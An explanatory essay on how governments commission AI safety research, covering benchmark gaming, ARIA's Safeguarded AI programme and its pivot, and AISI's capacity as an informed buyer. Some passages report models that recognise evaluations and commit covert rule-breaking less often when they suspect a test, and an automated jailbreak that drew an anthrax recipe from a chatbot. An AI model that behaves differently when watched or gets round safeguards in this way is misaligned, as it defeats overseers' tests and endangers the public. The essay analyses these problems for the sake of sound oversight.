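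w(a + b) − a²/2 − b²/(2k)

It does each kind of work until the last unit costs as much as it earns, which gives a = w and b = kw. The empty share of the score is then k/(1 + k). If k = 3, three quarters of the gain is empty, so with w = 1 the funder sees a score of 4 but has received only 1.

Paying more does not make the score any more honest. If w doubles, the score goes from 4 to 8 and the useful work from 1 to 2, so three quarters is still empty. What has changed is the waste, and the funder pays for that if it has to cover the contractor's costs. Its net benefit is then

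a − a²/2 − b²/(2k) = w − (1 + k)w²/2

The funder's net benefit is highest when w = 1/(1 + k). If empty points are impossible (k = 0), the funder should pay the full value of each point, for a net benefit of 1/2. If k = 3, it should pay a quarter of that value, for a net benefit of 1/8, and any w above 1/2 would be worse than offering no reward.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the classic analysis of this problem in 1991. They studied workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and showed that paying for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest. Their example was teachers who are paid according to test results and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also showed that in some cases an employer does best to pay a fixed wage. Their result is more pessimistic than the small model's, in which useful work always rises with the reward because the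 two kinds of effort don't compete. If a research team has a fixed number of hours, time spent on empty points reduces the time left for useful work, and a bigger reward can leave the funder with less of what it wanted.

The size of k matters in practice, and it differs between tests. It was small in speech recognition, because almost the only way to make fewer errors on unfamiliar recordings is to get better at recognising speech. It was larger in TrojAI, where each round's models shared features that a team could learn. A funder can lower k by keeping the test secret and changing it often, but can do much less about cases that nobody thought to include.

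Reputation can also be a reward, so a company that wants to look responsible has a reason to raise its published safety score even if no government pays it to do so.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A government that wants a number for AI safety can choose from many benchmarks, which are published tasks with scores. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on safety benchmarks and on general ability, and found that many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore make a bigger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety.

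The benchmarks may still have measured something related to safety. A more capable model may really be less likely to repeat a common medical myth, which is good. The finding matters more for what a government should buy. If a score goes up whenever companies build better models, they will raise it anyway, and public money adds little. *Safetywashing* goes further and proposes defining safety research by goals that can be separated empirically from general ability. That seems too strict as a definition, since a danger can be real even if better models happen to reduce it, but whether a proposed target can be separated in this way is a sensible first question to ask.

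The study is now two years old and covers models that companies have long since replaced. Later work has found more basic problems with how researchers build benchmarks. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About half aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests when comparing models, so a government would often be unable to tell whether a two-point difference between two models was due to chance.

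A newer problem is that the model may detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of conversations from tests and from real use and asked which was which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the same ROC-AUC measure that TrojAI used, well above guessing but below the human comparison group's 0.92.

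A model's ability to tell a test from real use matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be under test, and by altering that reasoning the researchers found that awareness of a test made covert actions rarer. So, in the terms of the small model, the improvement was probably part useful work and part empty. Nobody can say how much was useful, because measuring that would take a test the model doesn't recognise.

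This is worse than a team tuning its detector, because a contractor who games a score knows it is doing so and an inspector can catch it. Here the developers may be entirely sincere, and the training itself raises the score without the improvement the score is meant to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the problem as a growing one, and models have become considerably more capable since the experiments of 2025.

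### What a failed test can show

Governments should still consider the scores, because a test that can't show a model is safe may still show that it is dangerous. A test must meet different requirements for each use.

A safe model might pass a test 95 per cent of the time, and a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, because it often recognises the test and behaves well. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous before the test, a pass lowers that chance only to about 46 per cent, so it is very weak evidence of safety. A fail raises the chance to 80 per cent.

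A government wastes its money if it uses this test to approve models, but the test is useful for deciding which models to investigate. A funder might therefore do better to pay researchers to find failures than to raise pass rates. That kind of objective can be quite specific, for example "find conditions under which this monitor misses sabotage, and show that others can reproduce them". It also suits a field without settled methods, because researchers who disagree about what makes a model safe can usually agree that a particular failure is bad.

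The test is useful only if safe models rarely fail it and developers don't train on it. If safe models failed 20 per cent of the time, as often as dangerous ones, a failure would not help to tell them apart. If developers trained on the test, the failures might disappear while the danger remained. A government can hold the test and keep the questions private, as the testers did with TrojAI's models, but it has to tell the developer something about each failure if it wants the failure fixed. Each such report makes the test a little less useful for the next model.

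## Objectives that the funder may change

IARPA changed the main measure in TrojAI partway through, after teams had learned to improve their scores by adjusting the confidence levels their detectors produced. A funder can plan for corrections like this by setting an objective it expects to be partly wrong and giving someone the power to revise it. The funder then needs less foresight at the start, but it has to decide who may change the objective, when they may do so, and who will pay for the change.

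### Programme directors and their questions

DARPA has worked this way for decades. It hires programme managers from universities, companies and the military, typically for three to five years. Each manager proposes a programme, picks the teams, and can move money between teams or stop funding them. Britain copied the model when it created ARIA (Times Higher Education, *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*, 2025).

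An ARIA programme director starts by publishing a thesis arguing that some capability is possible, valuable and unlikely to appear without ARIA's help. The director then divides the work into technical areas and issues calls for each. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call (April 2025), expert reviewers give independent views, but the director chooses the projects and justifies the choice internally. The director also judges the portfolio as a whole, and so may choose a proposal that fills a gap over one that reviewers preferred.

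ARIA (2026) argues that fixed terms force directors to cut projects that aren't working and put more into promising ones. That is plausible, since a director with two years left can't wait long for a project to recover. But a fixed term also gives the director a reason to avoid work that will pay off only after the term ends.

DARPA tests proposed programmes with a list of questions known as the Heilmeier catechism. George Heilmeier directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, when its speech programme ended. In slightly shortened form, he asked:

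- What are you trying to do? Explain it without jargon.
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
- Who cares? What difference will success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What are the mid-term and final exams?

To answer these questions, a manager has to commit to a purpose, a problem and a rough result, but can change the method later. The mid-term exam is usually a stage gate, where the funder decides whether to continue, change or stop the work. The list covers how people do something today, but not how they will probably be doing it when the programme ends, which is an awkward gap for AI.

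### The first thesis of Safeguarded AI

David "davidad" Dalrymple was the first director of ARIA's £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, starts from the weakness of testing, which provides little evidence about inputs that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation in which someone might use the system.

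His proposal was a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. For a power grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers, helped by AI models, write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of harm. People audit both.
2. Developers train an AI system to control the grid, in a form that makes it easier to prove things about.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller keeps the risk of harm below a set limit.
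4. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the proof. The operator uses the controller only if the proof is valid.

One of Dalrymple's example specifications, in words, is

P(someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Nobody has to trust the AI model that finds the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid proof. But the proof applies only to the mathematical model of the grid, so if the engineers forgot that substations can flood, the guarantee does not cover floods.

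Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to overturn a common reason for thinking the idea hopeless.

| Technical area | The sceptic's claim | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets such a specification could not compete economically | A controller, tested in simulation, with a proven safety limit and better performance than uncertified rivals |
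| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation running such a system in practice |

He set a fairly exact final objective, which was for an AI system to improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness, in at least one narrow domain, by the end of the programme. His objectives for the underlying theory were much looser. Researchers working on it could switch problems every quarter or even every month, and he would judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work.

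Dalrymple also revised the thesis soon after publishing it. Critics told him he needed to understand users earlier, so he moved the first call for applications from last to second. He left open, among other questions, whether the machine learning area would attract strong enough people to Britain.

### A call for one team

ARIA planned to give that area £18 million, almost a third of the programme's money, in a single award. The April 2025 call was for a first phase, in which up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA hoped this would make the large award less risky, and warned that it might fund nobody if no team inspired enough confidence.

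The winner would have four technical objectives: to turn human knowledge into formal models, reason efficiently from those models, verify that a proposed action is safe, and train agents that switch to a safer backup when verification fails. ARIA admitted that it did not know which approaches would work and said that the purpose was to find out.

That June, ARIA opened the second phase to all teams, whether or not they were already funded. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for that phase, required applicants to propose a metric for each objective, establish a baseline with existing tools, and predict how the metric would change over two years. ARIA wanted the prediction to include the effect of general progress in AI. This request fills the gap in Heilmeier's list, though it left the forecast to applicants.

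Applications would be 30 to 50 pages long, with up to ten pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for nine questions about the organisation, on subjects including its legal form, board, security, staff incentives, recruitment and long-term income. The organisation had to be a British non-profit, and a company or university could take part only by helping to create a separate one. Each team also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6 million if it won. Ideally, it would also have letters from people willing to join.

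So ARIA was flexible about what the researchers would do but strict about who they were, because it thought the methods could be misused if they worked. In a field without settled methods, it is also sensible to choose a trustworthy organisation and let it choose its own approach. But planning a new organisation takes a lot of work, and little of that work is useful if the award is cancelled.

### Stopping the selection

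ARIA withdrew the award before choosing a recipient. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon arrive by default, so paying a dedicated team £18 million to develop them looked much less valuable.

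Dalrymple had already concluded that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody, but he had not thought of abandoning the process. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it, asking "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call. ARIA did not date these conversations, but applications were due on 1 October and Dalrymple recalled that the deadline was close, so ARIA may have made the decision well before it published the interview.

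This reversed the plan but was consistent with ARIA's principles. According to the first thesis, an ARIA programme should seek something unlikely to happen without ARIA, and Dalrymple no longer believed the machine learning work met this condition.

It is harder to say whether he was right, because the organisation never existed and nobody can compare what it would have achieved with what general progress has supplied. Some evidence supports him. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call on cybersecurity, cites a benchmark that asked off-the-shelf language models to write programs and prove that they met a specification. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in one programming language, 44 per cent in a second and 27 per cent in a third. This suggests that general progress was providing some of the ability to search for proofs. It is weaker evidence about modelling a power grid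 or training a controller with a dependable backup, which were also among the four objectives.

ARIA stopped because it expected somebody else to supply the result. The specification had not failed in any of the usual ways, since the objective was not obviously impossible and no contractor had gamed the measure. More detail in the call would not have prevented ARIA from stopping, and most of the detail already there, about boards and legal structures, was irrelevant to that decision.

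### The second thesis

ARIA moved the £18 million to the scaffolding area, which it later renamed tooling. This was a large addition to the area's funding. ARIA (2024) had put £3.5 million into its first call, on theory, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £14.2 million for the call on software and interfaces, so the transfer roughly equalled the two combined.

ARIA next changed the applications area, in early 2026, dropping a planned second call for work on physical systems such as energy and transport and making cybersecurity the main focus instead. ARIA wrote on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it did so because events had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous, dual-use AI might not become openly available. Around the same time Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

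In the second *Safeguarded AI* thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann gave two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, and an international agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now focus on making society more resilient by building open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents could use to write software and prove it correct.

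The second reason matters more for the objective. If ARIA had only decided that AI companies would build the proof-searching models, it would have changed only its method. But the original purpose was to show that people could use very powerful AI safely by confining it, and to persuade the world to do so. Protecting networks from attackers who use AI is a related purpose and easier to pursue alone, since a secure firewall is useful even if no other country adopts one, but it leaves the original question mostly unanswered. After ARIA cancelled the machine learning area, no part of the programme had the job of showing that a provably safe controller could compete with ordinary AI.

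### Eight-week objectives

ARIA built revision into the cybersecurity call of May 2026, which offered £20 million. Several "blue teams" would build software for critical uses and prove that it had certain security properties, while one "red team" tried to break it. The work runs in eight-week cycles:

1. For six weeks, each blue team builds and verifies something against a declared specification and a list of the attacks it should resist.
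2. For one week, the red team attacks it and reports what worked.
3. In the last week, the blue team reviews the report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

If a buyer can redirect a contract at any time, the supplier has promised little. ARIA's arrangement addresses this weakness by fixing the target for six weeks and using a strict test, in which a computer either accepts a proof or rejects it. After six weeks, the target can change completely. The red team is needed because a proof covers only what the specification mentions, and the specification may leave out a real method of attack. ARIA pays the blue teams on research funding terms, roughly a grant, and the red team on commercial service terms, roughly a contract.

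The cycles also reflect uncertainty about how much teams can achieve. According to ARIA, verifying seL4, a small operating system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years. About eight cycles fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, which gives a team of two to four people roughly two to four person-years of building time. To match seL4, AI would have to make the team roughly seven to 15 times as productive as the people who verified it. Nobody could say in May 2026 whether that was too ambitious or not ambitious enough, so a target fixed for the whole period would have been a guess.

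By late November 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including some on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October as the cut-off for another batch of blue teams, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. In early December ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's funding page, still described the call as open, but ARIA reserved the right to pause it, close it early or make no awards in a given round. The tooling area had no money left to allocate, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. By early December the first projects had completed only about one cycle, which is too early to judge the second thesis by its results.

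### What the power to stop is worth

A simple calculation with invented values shows why a funder would want to be able to stop a programme. Suppose the first phase costs £1 million and the second costs £18 million. The result is worth £40 million if it is still needed when the work is done, and nothing otherwise. There is a 30 per cent chance that it will still be needed, and by the end of the first phase the funder will know whether it will be.

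In millions of pounds, the average outcomes are:

commit to both phases at once: 0.3 × 40 − 1 − 18 = −7

decide after phase one: −1 + 0.3 × (40 − 18) = 5.6

The difference, £12.6 million, is the value of the power to stop. It equals the cost of the second phase (£18 million) multiplied by the chance that the money would be wasted (0.7).

A stage gate also makes riskier programmes worth starting. A funder that must commit to both phases at once breaks even when there is a 47.5 per cent chance that the result will be needed. With a stage gate, it breaks even at about 4.5 per cent.

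This calculation assumes that the funder always makes the right decision at the gate. If it is wrong 20 per cent of the time, sometimes stopping work that is needed and sometimes continuing work that isn't, the average gain falls to about £1.8 million. If it is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the programme loses slightly more than it gains, although it still does far better than one with no gate.

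Unlike the funder in the example, ARIA learned that it might not need the second phase by watching AI companies release better models, not from the five teams' work in the first phase. A funder that expects the decisive information to come from outside could wait for it instead of paying for a first phase. In the example, waiting would save the £1 million and raise the average gain to £6.6 million. The reason to pay for a first phase anyway is that the teams will be ready to start the second immediately if it turns out to be needed, which may be worth a lot when AI is moving quickly.

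### What it cost the applicants

The calculation includes only the funder's money. ARIA expected each first-phase team to have the equivalent of one or two people working full time for three and a half months, so five teams would have done between one and a half and three person-years of work. ARIA paid for that work, but it had also invited teams without first-phase funding, which had to cover their own costs. Other funders had to consider conditional promises of millions of pounds, and researchers had to consider leaving their jobs.

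ARIA had warned applicants that it might choose nobody, but they would reasonably have taken this to mean that the proposals might not be good enough, not that ARIA might stop wanting the work. A team can reduce the risk of rejection by writing a better proposal, but it can do nothing about a change in what ARIA wants.

ARIA might have spared applicants most of the work by scheduling a review in June, before it opened the second phase. The evidence was weaker then, and ARIA might have decided to go ahead anyway. But Dalrymple's account suggests that nobody asked whether the second phase was still needed until late in the process, even though he already expected to reject every team. Having the power to stop did not help until a colleague reminded him of it. A funder could guard against this with little effort by fixing a date in advance to review whether it still needs the research.

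Another precaution is to ask for shorter proposals, so that applicants waste less work if the funder changes its mind. For the cybersecurity call, ARIA limited blue teams' proposals to five pages, a tenth of the earlier limit. Shorter proposals do, however, give the funder less to judge.

### Accountability and one person's judgement

A funder that can change its objective may never have to admit failure, because it can replace a target it is about to miss. Failure would be harder to establish under the second thesis than under the first. Dalrymple had promised a system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Ammann defines success, in the narrow sense, as "credible proof points" and a toolkit that makes them possible, which leaves more room to argue at the end of 2027 about whether the objective was met.

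However, ARIA kept the first thesis online beside the second and explained what had changed, so anyone can compare them. That is better than quietly amending a contract. It would be better still if the funder wrote down at the start what evidence would justify a change, and had someone other than the director assess progress on the old objective before adopting a new one.

The government remains accountable for what the money is for if a director may rewrite the research question but needs outside approval to change the purpose. At ARIA, the distinction between these two changes is unclear. Parliament deliberately gave the agency a lot of independence and left it outside the Freedom of Information Act, so the public depends heavily on what ARIA chooses to explain.

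This kind of independence makes it more important that the people in charge have no competing interests. In September 2026, Matt Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair soon after taking a job at Anthropic. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that an MP had raised a possible conflict of interest. A government department had already reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The dispute was about his new job, not any decision on Safeguarded AI. But a funder that changes its objectives based on what it expects AI companies to build needs people with no stake in that forecast to make it.

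Even without such conflicts, the objective may follow one person's tastes. The new focus on verified software resembles HACMS, a DARPA programme that Kathleen Fisher had led. ARIA named her as its next chief executive nine days before it published the interview about the pivot. Her appointment may have had nothing to do with the pivot, since HACMS is the obvious precedent for anyone interested in provably secure software. Outsiders can't easily tell, and that is a problem with relying on one person's judgement, even when it is good. Dalrymple did test his view on colleagues, and a funder needs enough knowledgeable staff for that to be a real test.

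Changes of director add to the uncertainty. In October 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed Ammann as programme director. By 23 November its staff list no longer included her or any other director, but the page still carried the announcement of her appointment, so the omission may mean little. If she has left, her departure would be the programme's second change of director within a year, and researchers may reasonably wonder how long the current thesis will last.

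The objection with the most evidence is that researchers need stable funding, since scientists did well on the Howard Hughes institute's long appointments. The risk of cancellation can also reduce the value of a stage gate. In the worked example, if that risk keeps the strongest teams away and the result is worth £25 million instead of £40 million, the average gain falls from £5.6 million to £1.1 million.

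A funder can limit this by changing only what it has not yet promised. ARIA did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives, and it let the existing applications projects run to their scheduled end. One applications team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it. The team kept its grant but lost the chance to compete in a larger call that it might have expected to follow, although ARIA said it would consider extensions for a few teams. HASH can at least offer its models to drug companies. A university group that had hired two mathematicians in the hope of a second grant would have to find another way to pay them or let them go.

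## What makes a government an informed buyer

An informed buyer is a funder that can define its need, judge proposals, supervise the work and assess the result. ARIA cancelled its £18 million award because its staff could judge what AI companies would soon build anyway. A funder without such staff would have had to ask the applicants, who wanted the money, or the companies.

The American political scientist Donald Kettl, in *Sharing Power* (1993), used the term "smart buyer" for a government that knows what it wants and can judge what it has bought. Many governments had contracted work out in the hope that competition between firms would cut waste. Kettl found that they rarely bought in truly competitive markets, and that the weaker the competition, the more trouble they had managing the work. He still had no doubt that contracting could save money on commercially available services, as he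 told Congress in *Statement of Donald F. Kettl* (2016). Alignment research is not that kind of service, and the British government has bought several AI evaluations from suppliers that it thought had no rivals.

Nuclear regulators set a stricter standard, because a nuclear site's licence holder stays responsible for safety however much work it contracts out. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects each licence holder to be an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as being able to see where work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it and decide whether to accept it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition covers only specifying the work and assessing what is delivered. ONR's definition is better for research, because a buyer who can't see where work is needed could meet the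 agency's definition and still order the wrong study.

An informed buyer needs staff who can question a firm's evidence, as well as good scientific advice and skill in procurement. Suppose a firm offers a government a detector that caught 95 per cent of sabotage by AI models in trials. A chief scientific adviser can explain to ministers why such a detector would matter, and a procurement officer can run a fair competition and check that the firm delivered on time. But someone also has to ask whether the firm tested the detector only on models it had trained to misbehave, and even an excellent adviser and an excellent procurement officer might not think to.

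ONR inspectors check that licence holders are informed buyers. The inspectors ask how the company wrote its specification, assessed the technical quality of bids and judged the finished work. Auditors and parliamentary committees scrutinise a department that buys AI safety research, but they have much else to look at and seldom know the subject.

### Five decisions

**Choosing the problem.** The buyer has to know which harms it is responsible for preventing and what researchers don't yet know about them. Ministers can decide which harms those are. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and said that it would work on risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan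 for Change*). AISI's researchers then choose problems within those limits. According to the institute, they consider how severe a risk is, how much the most advanced models add to it, and whether a government body is best placed to deal with it.

To apply the last of these criteria, a buyer has to know what developers are already doing. Otherwise it might pay for another test of whether chatbots refuse to explain bomb-making, when developers run such tests constantly, and neglect research on how large groups of agents behave. Knowledge is also no use if the people who have it don't want to choose the research, as the British health department found in the 1970s.

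**Judging proposals.** Reviewers need to know which ideas are new, which have already failed and whether the team can do what it promises. Academics often know this better than officials, but in a small field many of them work or compete with the applicants.

Better reviewers can double the number of good projects a government funds with the same grants. Suppose the Alignment Project had exactly 800 applications, of which 80 were good. Reviewers who pass 80 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of weak ones would pass 64 good proposals and 144 weak ones. If AISI then filled its 60 places at random from these, about 18 of the funded projects would be good. If the reviewers passed only 5 per cent of the weak proposals, about 38 would be good.

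**Noticing failure.** The buyer needs someone who knows what normal progress looks like in each kind of work and who reads more than the summary. A mathematician who has proved nothing after six months may be doing fine, but an engineer whose monitoring software still doesn't run by then probably isn't. As for summaries, a team might report that a model passed every test for sabotage when the transcripts show that the model kept remarking that it was being tested. A supervisor who reads only the pass rate would miss this and approve the next payment.

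This takes time from people who have little to spare. If each of 60 projects needs five hours a month for a call and some reading, that is 300 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs. But no two people could follow cryptography, game theory and cognitive science, so AISI has to spread the work over many of its researchers. AISI's advertisement for one senior post, *Workstream Lead*, lists overseeing research by outsiders alongside leading a team's own work. ONR expects a formal handover whenever someone with this kind of responsibility changes jobs, which would be a sensible rule for research grants too.

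To accept a result, the buyer has to know what it shows and where it stops applying. The researchers who produced it know most about this, but they have an interest in the answer. A colleague who helped them shape the project isn't an ideal judge either.

The best way to check the sabotage detector would be to run it on models that the buyer has prepared in secret. That takes computing power and engineers, and a buyer without them has to trust the supplier's figures. But a buyer can accept the work without believing the supplier's claim. A government may owe a team its final payment for an honest, well-run experiment and still conclude that the detector is not ready to use.

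To use the research it commissions, a government needs someone who knows which decision the result bears on, when that decision is due and who can make it. Officials, rather than researchers, usually know this. Without such a person, the work may go unused, as much of the British agriculture ministry's research did.

AISI has unusually direct access to the people who decide. On 30 November 2026 it published a letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The same day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human involvement, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his view to conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies.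 He had spoken to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind two days earlier, so it is hard to say how much difference AISI's briefing made. But a prime minister who gets calls from developers needs someone working for him who can tell him which of their claims to believe.

### Capacity in four governments

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most publicly documented capacity. It reports more than 100 technical staff, and a June 2026 advertisement for its director gives a total of about 200 staff (AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*). An older advertisement, under the institute's previous name, put the total at around 250 (AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*), so the institute has either shrunk or changed how it counts. AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's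 *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026*. It also has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers.

Pay is a harder problem. Most technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Expression of Interest*. At the top level, £74,605 of this is ordinary civil service salary, and the rest is a "technical allowance" that doesn't count towards the pension. The director's post was advertised at £100,000 to £162,500, so AISI pays its top researchers about as much as the person who runs it. This is generous by civil service standards, but leading AI companies often advertise research jobs at more than twice AISI's top rate, plus shares. AISI competes by offering early access to models from several companies and freedom from product deadlines.

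The American centre has much less money than AISI, but it has the advantage that most of the leading developers are American. Its predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked both companies to let American authorities test new models before any foreign government did.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and people who promote AI research and industry. The office's €9 million tender suggests that it expects to buy much of its technical knowledge. It therefore needs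 enough experts of its own to tell whether a contractor's threshold for loss of control makes sense.

Canada's institute is even smaller. More than half of its budget goes to CIFAR's programme, which leaves less than C$5 million a year for everything else. ONR's approach to small nuclear operators suggests that a small buyer needs more expertise. ONR expects these operators to be particularly good at understanding what they buy because they rely more heavily on suppliers. Canada can get some of this expertise by putting money into joint funds such as the Alignment Project, where AISI's staff do much of the judging. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

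### Access that others can withdraw

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

By September, this access looked much less secure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, which it had never done before (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, told the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that Anthropic had given the model to nobody outside the United States. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models. The White House dropped the request in October after lobbying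 by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology", you have to be clear-eyed about how permanent any arrangement is (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. In May 2024 the Commons science committee was already concerned by reports that some developers had not given the institute their models before release, and it asked the government to name any that refused.

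Losing access to new models would harm some of the five decisions more than others. AISI could still choose problems and judge most proposals in mathematics. But it would find it much harder to accept a result about how the latest models behave, because it could not repeat the experiment until the public had access to those models.

### Whether a buyer has to do research

ONR does not require a licence holder to be able to do the detailed analysis it commissions. If a contractor writes part of the safety case, the licence holder has to know whether the contractor used a suitable method and the right data, understand the limits of the analysis, and be able to challenge it. The licence holder must also be able to present the argument to the regulator without relying on the contractor. By this standard, AISI could employ a modest number of well-read experts and leave the experiments to others.

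Doing its own research has drawbacks for a buyer. Universities can't employ the researchers AISI hires, and researchers tend to favour their own methods. The Alignment Project's emphasis on debate may be an example. A funder with its own results to defend may also be slow to pay for work that might overturn them.

People learn to judge research largely by doing it. In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that companies do research partly so that they can recognise and use what others discover, an ability they called absorptive capacity. AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, illustrates this. In a test described by The Indian Express, the team asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of varied prompts, and eventually it gave them a recipe. The team also got past the safeguards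 on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. People who have done this work know how long a competent attack takes, so if a contractor reports that a model withstood every attack for a week, they can tell from the details whether the contractor tried hard.

In practice, too, few good AI researchers would accept a job that consisted only of placing and supervising contracts, which is what the agriculture ministry's scientists mostly came to do.

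How much research the buyer needs to do depends on how others can check the result. Outside mathematicians, and sometimes software, can check a proof, although someone still has to ask whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real systems. An experiment on a language model depends on dozens of small choices about prompts, sampling and effort. A report may not mention these choices, and only an experienced person would ask about them. ONR can also be relaxed about detailed analysis because nuclear engineering has accepted standards to check it against. AI safety mostly lacks such standards, so the case for in-house research is stronger there than in the nuclear industry, where the idea of an informed buyer came from. A reasonable minimum is enough staff, computing power and model access to repeat any experiment on which a large decision depends.

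### Developers' money

The companies that supply AISI with models are also among its funders. OpenAI announced $7.5 million (about £5.6 million by its own conversion) for the Alignment Project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The UK government confirmed the amount, which is about a fifth of the £27 million fund and enough for roughly 12 projects of average size. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund.

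In its brief description of the terms, OpenAI says that its grant pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved, and neither creates a new selection process nor influences the existing one. A charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer the grant. The timing supports OpenAI's account, because AISI had published its research questions and collected applications months before OpenAI joined. But the account is OpenAI's own and covers only OpenAI's grant. AISI might still choose topics for later programmes in the hope of another contribution.

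The best evidence that sponsors affect results comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for the research network Cochrane, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by drug and device makers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. The effect is probably weaker for Alignment Project grants, because most of them support methods that any developer could use, whereas manufacturers often help design the trials of their own products.

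A sponsor can damage trust in a result without influencing it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. It then became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and nobody showed that it had broken the agreement. But Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and many people trusted the score less than they would have if another organisation had paid.

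Developers can also influence which questions are considered suitable for outside researchers. OpenAI suggests that companies are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. This division accurately reflects who has the equipment, but if a government planned its research this way, the evidence about how real models behave would stay with the companies that sell them. A public fund that takes developers' money should probably also ask for model access, on terms that the developer can't change after seeing the results.

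### People who work for both sides

Most experts on advanced AI have worked for a developer. Geoffrey Irving came to AISI after leading teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, AISI's former chief technology officer, once led OpenAI's governance team. In September 2026 she became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

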